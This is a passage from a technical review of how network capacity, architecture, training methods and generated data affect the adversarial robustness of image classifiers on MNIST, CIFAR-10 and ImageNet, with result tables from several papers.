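The law assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits them so closely that it must memorise some of that noise. It also assumes that the inputs are spread out like points on a high-dimensional sphere (the "isoperimetry" of the title), that the weights are bounded, and that the output changes smoothly with the weights.

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the labels. On inputs spread out in this way, its output hardly varies: typical deviations are about L/√d.
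2. Such a flat function is very unlikely to match the noise in n labels. The probability is roughly exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) functions that differ noticeably from each other.
4. For at least one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

For MNIST, n is 60,000 and d is 784, so nd is about 47 million. The bound is about 22 for a network with 100,000 parameters and about 2.2 for one with 10 million. It falls to 1 only at about 47 million parameters, although roughly 60,000 are enough to memorise the labels. Fitting the labels smoothly can therefore take about d times as many parameters as fitting them at all. These numbers are only a guide, partly because the bound omits constants and digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If the effective dimension were 20, the bound at 100,000 parameters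 would be about 3.5.

The law sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, but a trained network can have a much larger one, so a large network need not be robust. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the formula gives a minimum of about 2, yet the undefended WRN-28-10 on RobustBench has 0.0% robust accuracy. A small network can also have a constant below the law's minimum if it does not fit the noisy labels. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same output for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero but has learned nothing.

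In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) looked for the predicted trend in 26 small convolutional networks with roughly 10,000 to 1 million parameters. He trained each one five times on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then attacked it with FGSM and a 20-step PGD. Performance rose roughly in line with network size and levelled off among the largest networks, though some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones.

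This is weak support for the law. Borji trained all the networks on clean images only, and his main plots show the average of clean and robust accuracy, so a network can score higher by improving on clean images alone. When he divided by clean accuracy, the trend weakened but did not disappear. Borji also points out that the attacks were limited in the ℓ∞ norm, while the law concerns ℓ2 distances. He cites the law's prediction that a robust ImageNet model would need on the order of 10 billion parameters.

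### The capacity experiment of Mądry and colleagues

The experiment that drew attention to capacity varied both the size of the network and how it was trained. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled all three numbers. Four doublings give 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, the size of their main MNIST network. The perturbation budget was 0.3.

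The CIFAR-10 experiments used the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They compared only two network sizes, a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many parameters. The wide version reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. Comparing two sizes can show that capacity matters, but not how large a network needs to be.

They trained every network in three ways.

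Among networks trained on clean images, larger ones were more accurate and also resisted FGSM better, especially at small budgets. But capacity alone gave limited protection, and the main MNIST network, trained this way, scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM at the full budget.

Networks trained on FGSM images with large perturbation budgets learned to recognise the perturbation instead of resisting it. They did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. For a given set of weights, FGSM produces only one perturbed copy of each image, and these copies have enough in common for a network to overfit to them. At small budgets, the loss is nearly linear around each image, so FGSM finds almost the same perturbations as PGD and works reasonably well for training.

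When trained on PGD images, the smallest networks collapsed to predicting a single class, although they had enough capacity to learn an accurate classifier from clean images. Among larger networks, the loss on the perturbed training images fell steadily with size. Training loss by itself does not measure how much of this improvement carried over to test images.

Kim and Wang repeated the MNIST part with the same family of networks and the same budget, and added an even smaller network. Their results show the network sizes at which performance on the two tasks diverges. The parameter counts below follow from the layer sizes, as before.

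| Filters | Hidden units | Parameters | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 32 | about 3,600 | about 95% | collapses |
| 2 and 4 | 64 | about 13,500 | about 97% | collapses |
| 4 and 8 | 128 | about 52,500 | over 99% | collapses |
| 8 and 16 | 256 | about 207,000 | over 99% | no collapse |

The network with 4 and 8 filters has enough capacity to classify clean digits, but after PGD training it gives the same answer for every input.

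### How training ends in a single class

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) studies why training can easily get stuck on the constant answer. Its findings, combined with some arithmetic on the loss, suggest the following sequence.

1. At the start the weights are small, and the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 10%. The cross-entropy loss is then log 10, or about 2.30. Liu and colleagues measured average losses between 2.30 and 2.34 for randomly drawn weights.
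2. The network begins to pick up features that help it tell the classes apart. PGD alters those same features, and a network with only two or four filters has little else to rely on.
3. Confident mistakes are expensive. Suppose the network gives the correct class 90% when the attack fails, for a loss of 0.11, and 1% when it succeeds, for a loss of 4.61. Once the attack succeeds on more than about 49% of images, the average loss exceeds 2.30, and the network would do better by giving every class 10%.
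4. The updates therefore make the output depend less on the image. In a ReLU network, this favours "dead" units, which output zero for every training image and so cannot respond to a perturbation.
5. If every unit in one layer dies, the layer blocks the gradient, and the layers before it stop learning. The layers after it receive the same input for every image. They can still adjust their output, but only to another constant.

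The last step explains why width matters so much. If each filter in a layer has an even chance of dying, independently of the others, all of them die with probability 1/4 in a layer of two, 1/16 in a layer of four, and less than one in a billion in a layer of 32. Real filters do not die independently, but Liu and colleagues likewise find that dead layers usually occur in narrow networks with a large perturbation budget.

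A large perturbation budget slows training even before any layer dies. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 weight updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets. At larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved away from their initial values more slowly, and the training error took longer to fall.

For linear classifiers, they prove the stronger result that, above a certain budget, setting all weights to zero minimises the loss. For example, take a single input x = 1 and a classifier with one weight θ and loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θx becomes more negative. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can lower x to 0.4 at most. A weight of −5 then gives a loss of 0.13, much lower than the 0.69 at θ = 0. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can lower x to −0.2, and the same weight gives a loss of 1.31. Every nonzero weight now gives a higher loss than θ = 0, so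 the best classifier ignores its input.

So in the linear case, no better solution exists. The proof does not extend to deep networks because their loss has many local minima. A deep network may therefore collapse even when a robust solution exists elsewhere in its weight space.

### Missing solution or failed search

One way to find out is to change only the training procedure and see whether the same small network still collapses. Liu and colleagues did this by raising the perturbation budget gradually, a method known as ε warm-up. In its linear form, the budget after t of T epochs (passes through the training data) is

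$$\varepsilon(t) = \min\left(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\; \varepsilon_{\max}\cdot\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

The MNIST schedule uses a target of 0.4 and an ε_max of 0.8, so the perturbation budget starts at zero and reaches its full value halfway through. By then the network has learned features that work on clean and slightly perturbed digits, so training at the full budget doesn't start from the flat region around a constant prediction. A cosine version raises the budget along a smooth curve. Warming up the learning rate instead of the budget did not have the same benefit.

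Liu and colleagues' MNIST networks have the same filter and hidden-unit counts as those in Kim and Wang's table. At a constant budget of 0.4, the network with 4 and 8 filters and the one with 8 and 16 both failed to train. With either warm-up, both networks trained and reached results that Liu and colleagues describe as competitive. The network with 4 and 8 filters also collapses in Kim and Wang's PGD training at a budget of 0.3. It can evidently represent a fairly robust classifier, even at 0.4, but ordinary adversarial training does not find it.

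Warm-up makes much less difference to networks that can train without it. The table shows robust accuracy under the most damaging of the five attacks that Liu and colleagues ran on each model.

| Network | Constant budget | Linear warm-up | Cosine warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32 and 64 filters, ε = 0.4 | 80.4% | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 | 42.7% | 44.3% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, ε = 8/255 | 41.4% | 41.6% | 41.1% |

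VGG, an older convolutional design without the shortcuts of a residual network, gains almost nothing from warm-up. The narrow MNIST networks, however, need warm-up to become working classifiers, and without it they give the same prediction for every input.

Kim and Wang's method, SENSE, instead prevents collapse by limiting how badly an attack can mislead the network during training. It runs PGD on each training image as usual, but checks the probability of the correct class after every step. If that probability falls below a threshold c, SENSE stops and trains on the image from the previous step. It does not perturb images that the network already misclassifies.

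With c = 0.7, an image that starts above the threshold can contribute a loss of at most −log 0.7, or 0.36. This is far below the 2.30 loss of a constant answer, so the attack can no longer make a constant answer preferable. In the MNIST experiments, SENSE also starts from a network trained on clean digits, which should help it avoid the flat region at the beginning of training.

None of the four MNIST networks in the table above collapsed under SENSE at any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. At c = 0, the limit disappears, and SENSE's only remaining restriction is that it does not perturb images that are already misclassified. Only the smallest network collapsed in that setting. For the networks with 13,500 and 52,500 parameters, leaving those images unperturbed was enough to prevent collapse, which again suggests that they had the capacity for a better solution than the one PGD training found.

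A linear classifier has no fully robust solution on the three clusters. Ordinary adversarial training never converged on them, and the line kept switching between two positions. SENSE avoided collapse, but the classifier still lacked the capacity for full robustness. It converged to something close to the vertical line, which keeps clean accuracy high but gives up most of the robustness.

CIFAR-10 results show both effects. Kim and Wang trained the small convolutional network from PyTorch's beginner tutorial, which has about 62,000 parameters, and a version whose fully connected layers are four times as wide. They attacked the first 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD and five restarts.

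| Training | Small network: clean / robust | Wider network: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 68.8% / 0.0% | 76.0% / 0.0% |
| PGD training | collapses | 49.1% / 31.5% |
| SENSE, c = 0.1 | 57.9% / 25.9% | 61.5% / 27.6% |
| SENSE, c = 0.5 | 64.1% / 6.9% | 70.2% / 11.2% |
| SENSE, c = 0.7 | 67.4% / 0.7% | 72.1% / 4.7% |

A collapsed network scores about 10% on CIFAR-10, so on the small network the best setting of SENSE has a defence gain of about 16 points over PGD training. On the wider network the gain is −3.9 points. With 1,000 test images, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so SENSE may not actually be worse than PGD training on the wider network, but the 16-point gain has clearly disappeared. SENSE does keep more clean accuracy on the wider network, by 12 points at c = 0.1.

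The small network can also escape collapse without becoming robust. At c = 0.5 and c = 0.7, its robust accuracy is lower than that of a network that always gives the same answer.

Kim and Wang also trained four residual networks with 20 to 56 layers and 57 to 179 times fewer parameters than a WRN-34-10. With c = 0.7, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% at 20 layers to 34.3% at 56 layers, and clean accuracy from 87.5% to 89.5%. They suggest these networks may be too small for PGD training but did not train them that way, so the gain from SENSE at these sizes is unknown.

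The evidence on collapse therefore points mostly to training failing to find a useful solution, since networks that collapse under one training method often learn something useful under another. Capacity does still seem to limit how robust they can become. The best robust accuracy for the small CIFAR-10 network was 25.9%, and even the wider one reached only 31.5%, while PGD training gives a ResNet-18 well over 40%.

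### Small networks made from large ones

Another way to test whether a small network can be robust is to train a large network adversarially and then prune it, removing weights or whole filters that contribute little. If the pruned network is robust, its architecture can represent a robust solution, whether or not training from random weights would find it. Liu and colleagues cite pruned networks as evidence of this.

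*Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) combines adversarial training and pruning in one procedure. It also tests training the small network directly, which did not give both high clean accuracy and robustness, even when the small network started with weights taken from the large one.

Pruned networks are not always comparable to narrow ones, because some pruning methods delete individual weights and leave the number of filters unchanged. A wide network with 95% of its weights removed may have as many parameters as a narrow one, but it still has many more units per layer, so it is less prone to dead layers. Only a robust pruned network with the same layer widths as a collapsed network proves that the collapsed network had a robust solution. Removing whole filters is a more direct way to get a pruned network with those widths.

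Distillation keeps the small architecture but changes its training targets. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), a small student network receives perturbed images and learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large robust teacher gives for the clean versions. These probabilities contain more information than a single correct label because they also indicate which other classes the image resembles. The students were more robust than networks of the same architecture that were adversarially trained without a teacher, so that training had not used all of the small network's capacity.

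Pruning and distillation both complicate comparisons of defences. The small network they produce has few parameters at test time, but a large network influenced its weights. If a paper compares it with a small network trained from scratch, the measured difference includes the benefit of using the large network as well as the effect of any other change to the training.

### Growing the network during training

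In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do the opposite of pruning and enlarge the network while it trains. They use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The inner layer of each of its eight residual blocks starts at a quarter of its usual width. At regular intervals, GRAPE widens one of these layers by about 15%, so a layer reaches its usual width after ten expansions. The new channels start with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them doesn't change the function the network computes, and training can then put them to use.

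GRAPE widens the block with the highest ratio of effective rank to inner width. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a block's outputs vary along, and GRAPE measures it by passing perturbed images through the network. GRAPE also adds a stabilisation term to the loss, adapted from earlier methods, which discourages solutions that a small change to the weights would spoil.

Ye and colleagues tested the parts separately. All the networks in the table need nearly the same amount of computation to classify an image.

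| Training method | Relative parameter count | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, fixed network | 1.00 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 0.75 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilisation only, fixed network | 1.00 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilisation and growth in a fixed order | 1.00 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| GRAPE (stabilisation and guided growth) | 0.79 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

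The headline result is a gain of 5.24 points, from 51.70% to 56.94%. Stabilisation on a fixed network accounts for 4.35 of those points. Growing the blocks in a fixed order adds 0.47, and choosing them by their score adds another 0.42. Results can vary by about that much between training runs of the same network, and Ye and colleagues don't report the spread across runs.

They regard the network grown in a fixed order as their clearest evidence that the path of training matters, because it ends with the same architecture as the ordinary ResNet-18 and still scores 4.82 points more. But that network also had the stabilisation term, and it beats a fixed network with the same term by only 0.47 points. Growth without stabilisation is better evidence because it gains 1.58 points with a quarter fewer parameters, although that network ends with a different distribution of widths. All these tests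 used 20-step PGD as the attack, so the scores may also be lower under AutoAttack.

The saving in parameters is more convincing than the gain in robustness. GRAPE matches or slightly exceeds the stabilised ResNet-18 with 21% fewer parameters, which fits the evidence from pruning and distillation that ordinary training leaves some capacity unused. This result does not show that growing a network can prevent collapse, because the fixed ResNet-18 already trains successfully from the start. Ye and colleagues did not test the method on networks like the small ones on MNIST, where a gradual start made the largest difference.

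## What extra capacity buys in adversarially trained networks

Once a network is large enough to train without collapsing, extra capacity usually makes it more robust. The gain depends on how strongly the training penalises unstable predictions, which layers get the extra parameters, and how many images the network trains on.

### Inception networks at half and double width

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested the effect of network size using ImageNet. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution of Inception v3, an image classifier, by a factor between 0.5 and 2. At each size they trained one network on clean images and another on batches in which half the images were adversarial. The training attack took one gradient step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

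Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy, because clean accuracy rose with network size. In adversarially trained networks, this ratio kept rising with size, and it came close to 1 against one-step attacks when the networks had twice the usual number of filters. In networks trained on clean images, the ratio peaked at an intermediate size. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the largest of these may overfit in some respect, but an undefended network's ratio also depends on how well the attack works on it.

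Under multi-step attacks, the ratio still tended to rise with size, with some exceptions, but never came near 1. At the standard size and a budget of 16 (on pixel values from 0 to 255), adversarial training raised accuracy under a multi-step version of the training attack only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Training on multi-step attacks brought no benefit, and Kurakin and colleagues thought it might need much larger networks to work. Xie and colleagues later made it work with a ResNet-152.

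A ratio near 1 can also mean that the attack is faulty. Inception v3, trained and tested with FGSM, classified 87.0% of perturbed images correctly at a budget of 16, but only 76.6% of clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network had learned to predict the label from the perturbation.

Kurakin and colleagues also made the network deeper by adding two blocks. At a budget of 8, under the one-step attack, the results were:

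| Network | Clean accuracy, undefended / defended | Robust accuracy, undefended / defended | Defence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78.4% / 77.6% | 27.2% / 74.5% | 47.3 points |
| Two extra blocks | 78.7% / 78.1% | 30.0% / 75.6% | 45.6 points |

The paper concludes that the deeper network benefits more from adversarial training. It has higher robust accuracy and loses less clean accuracy (0.6 points against 0.8). But its defence gain is smaller at this budget and the three others tested, because the deeper network also scores higher without the defence.

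### Wider networks need stronger regularisation

Much of the evidence for large networks on CIFAR-10 comes from record scores. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WRN-70-16 and no extra data, and *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* cites them as finding that deeper models perform better. The previous best, 53.74%, came from a WRN-34-20, which has about 80 million fewer parameters. Gowal and colleagues also improved the training, for example by averaging the weights, so the difference between the scores doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

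Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the width and held the rest of the network fixed. They write the training objective as two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss on clean images. The second is the extra loss that an attacker can cause, and λ sets its weight. At λ = 1, the clean losses cancel, leaving the loss used in ordinary adversarial training. TRADES, a widely used method from 2019, replaces the second term with a measure of how much the predictions for the clean and perturbed images differ.

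Wu and colleagues split robustness in a similar way. They call an image stable if no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if it is correctly classified and stable. The table shows their TRADES results under 20-step PGD. The value λ = 6 comes from the original TRADES work, which tuned it on a ResNet-18 and then used it on wider networks.

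| Network | Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | Stable images, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best λ tested | Robust accuracy, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| WRN-34-5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

At a fixed λ, widening the network raises clean accuracy and lowers stability. From width 5 to width 10, the two effects roughly cancel, and robust accuracy falls by 0.27 points. With the best λ for each width, robust accuracy rises by 0.82 points.

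A fixed λ can therefore bias comparisons between defences as well as between widths. Wu and colleagues also tuned ordinary adversarial training, with λ from 1 to 2, and their results give the following gains for TRADES over that baseline.

| Network | TRADES at λ = 6, baseline at λ = 1 | Both at their best λ |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | −0.2 points | −1.2 points |
| WRN-34-5 | +3.6 points | +1.3 points |
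| WRN-34-10 | +4.1 points | +0.7 points |

The baseline explains most of why TRADES, at the usual settings, seems to work on wide networks and fail on narrow ones. Ordinary adversarial training loses 1.3 points at width 1 and 5.7 points at width 10 when λ is left at 1. Any new method that regularises more strongly would gain part of those 5.7 points from that alone. The remaining gain of 0.7 points may also be an overestimate, since the best λ for the widest baseline was 2, the largest value tested.

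Whether extra width reduces robustness depends on the attack used to measure it. At λ = 6, Wu and colleagues found the WRN-34-10 slightly weaker than the WRN-34-5 under PGD, but 0.5 to 0.9 points stronger under each of three other attacks. Raising λ from 6 to 18 on the wider network added 2.1 points under PGD, 1.4 under FAB and about 0.5 under the other two. Results under all four attacks support using a larger λ for the wider network, but the PGD figures exaggerate its effect.

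To explain the drop in stability, Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how sharply the loss can change near an image. The bound grows with the square root of the width. It applies to fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, so it is only suggestive for a WRN. However, Wu and colleagues also measured sharper changes in wider WRNs during training. These results are compatible with the universal law of robustness, under which larger networks can be smoother, because a network large enough to have a smooth solution may still need a stronger penalty to find it.

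Tuning λ on a wide network takes many GPU hours. Width adjusted regularisation shortens the process by first tuning λ on a very thin network and recording the ratio between the two terms of the objective at the end of training. It then trains the wide network, adjusting λ after each batch to keep the ratio near that value. For the WRN-34-10, this gave λ = 16.4 and reached 56.46% in 50 GPU hours, instead of the 192 needed to try six values. Anyone comparing defences across widths could use the same method to find a suitable λ for each baseline.

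### Where to put the parameters

A WRN-34-10 has three stages of five blocks each. From one stage to the next, the feature maps halve in height and width and the number of channels doubles. A block in the last stage therefore has about 16 times as many parameters as one in the first, and the last stage holds about three quarters of the total. The last stage needs about the same computation as the first because it works on a sixteenth as many positions.

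In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues adversarially trained 125 networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of three stages. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about 6 percentage points. The top five all had one or three blocks in the last stage.

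| Network (accuracy under 20-step PGD) | Parameters | Robust accuracy | Standard WRN-34-10 in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7 and 1 blocks | 22.2 million | 54.03% | 51.43% |
| Standard depth, last stage 4 times as wide as a thin network instead of 10 | 17.1 million | 54.28% | 52.04% |

The standard network scored 51.43% in one test and 52.04% in the other, so differences of half a point mean little. Luck also likely raised the score of the best of the 125 networks a little. The network in the first result has fewer parameters than the standard one but takes slightly more computation to run, because it has 17 blocks instead of 15 and blocks in all stages need similar computation. Narrowing the last stage, by contrast, reduces the parameter count and cuts computation by over a quarter.

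This works only up to a point, since a network with its last stage removed entirely scored 2 points lower than the standard one. Huang and colleagues found that the outputs of their smaller designs changed less under attack, and they suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output.

They then scaled the narrowed design up and down without changing its layout, which gives a fairly clean measure of what capacity adds.

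| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The first fourfold increase in parameters adds 3.2 points of robust accuracy. The next sixteenfold increase adds 1.3. Clean accuracy keeps rising for longer.

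The largest of these networks, WRN-34-R, has nearly the same number of parameters as a standard WRN-34-12 and was 0.6 to 1.6 points more robust under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 across four training methods. However, *Revisiting Residual Networks* reports that it also needs twice the computation. That paper retrained both networks with TRADES, and WRN-34-R scored 53.23% while WRN-34-12 scored 51.97%. A standard WRN-46-14, which needs about as much computation as WRN-34-R, scored 52.63%. The new layout therefore gained 1.26 points at a similar parameter count and 0.60 points at similar computation.

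### Redesigned networks at a fixed budget

*Revisiting Residual Networks* compares networks that use similar amounts of computation and redesigns the residual block. The new block splits its main convolution into several smaller ones that feed into each other, and adds a component that rescales the channels. A separate rule favours deep, narrow networks with a small last stage. The following scores are for networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack.

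| Operations per image | Standard WRN | Robust accuracy | Redesigned network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 5 billion | WRN-28-10, 36.5 million parameters | 51.66% | 19.2 million parameters | 54.42% |
| about 10 billion | WRN-34-12, 66.5 million | 51.97% | 39.0 million | 55.49% |
| about 19 billion | WRN-46-14, 128 million | 52.63% | 75.9 million | 55.84% |
| about 39 billion | WRN-70-16, 267 million | 52.80% | 147 million | 56.29% |

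Going from the smallest standard WRN to the largest adds 1.1 points of robust accuracy, while redesigning a network with the same amount of computation adds about 3. The smallest redesigned network beats the WRN-70-16 with a fourteenth of the parameters. A poor design can lower robust accuracy by as much as a good one raises it. RobNet-large-v2, an earlier architecture meant to be robust, scored 47.48% with about 5 billion operations.

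Most of the gain seems to come from the design of the residual block. In a network the size of a WRN-70-16, changing only the block raised accuracy under a 40-step attack by 3.3 points, with almost the same parameter count and computation. For depth and width, the best results came when the ratio of the total number of blocks to the sum of the three stages' width factors was about 7 to 3. Beyond that ratio, making the network deeper and narrower quickly reduced robustness.

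Architecture also matters on ImageNet. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that many studies of architecture let capacity change too, which makes the source of a gain unclear. They kept their networks near the 26 million parameters of a ResNet-50 and changed one component at a time. Under 10-step PGD at a budget of 4/255, the ResNet-50 scored 30.43%. A deeper network with a very short last stage scored 33.33%, and larger 7×7 filters raised the score to 34.67%. Spacing out the filter weights to cover a wider area reduced the score below the baseline, to 27.97%.

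These gains do not simply add up. Three changes to the width settings each helped alone, but together they scored lower than any one of them. Results from one dataset may also not hold on another. The standard form of squeeze-and-excitation, a component that rescales channels, raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points in Peng and colleagues' ImageNet tests but lowered it by about half a point in the CIFAR-10 tests of *Revisiting Residual Networks*, where only a modified version helped. Peng and colleagues used one-step adversarial training in their component tests to save time. Very deep, narrow networks suddenly lost their robustness under this training, so the best depth may differ with multi-step training.

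### Gains from architecture beside gains from training

One figure in *Revisiting Residual Networks* sets architecture and training methods side by side. Its first half starts from a WRN-28-10 and shows that changes to the architecture can move accuracy under PGD by as much as a change of training method. The second half traces progress on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without extra data:

| Year | Method | Network | Robust accuracy |
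|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Early stopping | WRN-34-20 | 53.42% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 57.20% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 60.07% |
| 2022 | Redesigned network | 147 million parameters | 61.10% |

Only two steps keep the architecture fixed. TRADES gains 9.0 points over Mądry and colleagues on a WRN-34-10, and Rebuffi and colleagues gain 2.9 over Gowal and colleagues on a WRN-70-16. The last step adds 1.0 point from architecture while nearly halving the parameter count. (The redesigned network has 147 million parameters, not 39.4 million, which is its computation in billions of operations.)

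The 9.0-point gain for TRADES overstates the benefit of a better training objective, because the 2018 model is a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-12 with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, and kept the best version from each run. Ordinary adversarial training scored 49.18% and TRADES scored 51.83%. The 2.65-point difference is about the same as the gain from redesigning the network.

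### Robust overfitting and extra images

Keeping the best version matters because of robust overfitting. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often falls while the network continues to improve on its training images. Rice and colleagues described the problem in 2020. Wu and colleagues traced it mainly to falling stability, since clean accuracy holds up. Huang and colleagues' AutoAttack scores show its size:

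| CIFAR-10 network and training | Best version | Last version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 9.2 million parameters | 39.84% | 37.21% | 2.6 points |
| DenseNet-121, 7.0 million | 50.34% | 47.16% | 3.2 points |
| WRN-34-12, 66.5 million | 49.18% | 46.06% | 3.1 points |
| WRN-34-12 with 500,000 extra images | 60.96% | 60.90% | 0.1 points |

The DenseNet loses about as much as a WRN with nearly ten times as many parameters, so size alone does not determine the loss. Comparing the best version of a new defence with the last version of its baseline could show a 3-point gain even if the defence were no better.

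With 500,000 extra images, the overfitting almost disappears and robust accuracy rises by nearly 12 points. The last row also uses a different training method, so not all of the rise comes from the images. The rise is still far larger than any gain from increasing model size among the WRNs above.

An image generator trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can produce millions more to train on. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 100 million generated images raised robust accuracy by about 8 points on a ResNet-18 and by 9 points on both a WRN-28-10 and a WRN-70-16. The WRN-70-16's lead over the ResNet-18 grew from 6.5 to 7.6 points. Larger networks thus seem to benefit somewhat more from the extra data, but the ResNet-18's gain is nearly as large.

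### A joint scaling law for networks and data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula to the combined effect of network size, number of images and image quality. They trained eight WRNs, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. With rare exceptions, each network was trained on each image only once. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and their generators' scores ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

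Their main formula can be rearranged as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{v}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{u}$$

Here L is the TRADES loss on the test set, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The loss combines clean and adversarial performance. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network reduces only the first term, and more images reduce only the second. Neither reduces the third term, although better images can.

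Because the formula adds its terms, enlarging the network reduces the predicted loss by the same amount regardless of the number of images. This may not hold when a network trains on the same 50,000 images hundreds of times, as in the experiments where robust overfitting occurs.

Training cost in these experiments is close to 7,822 × N × D operations. For a given budget, the formula then gives the best split between network and data:

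$$N^{*}\propto \text{operations}^{0.48},\qquad D^{*}\propto \text{operations}^{0.52}$$

With 100 times the computation, the network should have about 9 times as many parameters and train on about 11 times as many images. The exact size is not very important. A network half that size reaches the same predicted loss with about 10% more computation if it trains on about 2.2 times as many images.

In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reported a record 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WRN-70-16. Using the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that this network was too large for its training budget. With the same computation, they trained a WRN-82-8 on more images and reached 71.59%, using 79 million parameters instead of the WRN-70-16's 267 million. A larger network can therefore be less robust than a smaller one simply because it leaves less of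 the budget for data. The best network size may depend on whether networks are compared at equal training computation or on the same images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also forecast an upper limit on robust accuracy. With perfect images (FID = 0), the fitted minimum loss is 0.48, or 0.52 under a more complicated formula. They convert this into a robust accuracy of about 90% and estimate that coming close to it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

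That limit is much less certain than the advice about training. The best images had an FID of 1.65, so the forecast extrapolates in image quality as well as in size. It also depends on choosing a formula in which the loss has a floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, the two formulas with a floor put it at 0.55 and 0.56, but a simpler power law without one predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. All the networks were WRNs on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Residual Networks* shows that a redesigned architecture can be more robust with the same number of parameters, so the fitted constants probably apply only to WRNs.

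A small test with people also supports a limit below 100% on robust accuracy. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Assuming people could recognise all the other test images, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team judged that 727 of the misclassified images no longer clearly showed their original class. Extra capacity cannot recover a label that the attack has erased, and leaving those images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three raters from one team are too few to estimate the limit precisely.

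### The best CIFAR-10 scores

The network in that test is a WRN-94-16, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 on real images and 300 million generated ones. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71%, 3.0 points above the 2023 WRN-70-16 record. The larger network, additional images and larger training budget all contributed to the gain. Between 2020 and 2023, better training and generated images had already raised the best WRN-70-16 score by more than 13 points, with no increase in network size.

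MeanSparse, which uses the same WRN-94-16, has topped RobustBench since 2024 with 75.28%. Its lead disappears under the attack adapted to it, so 73.71% is the safer figure for the best result on the list. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may understate what researchers had achieved by 2026.

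## How capacity changes what an attack can find

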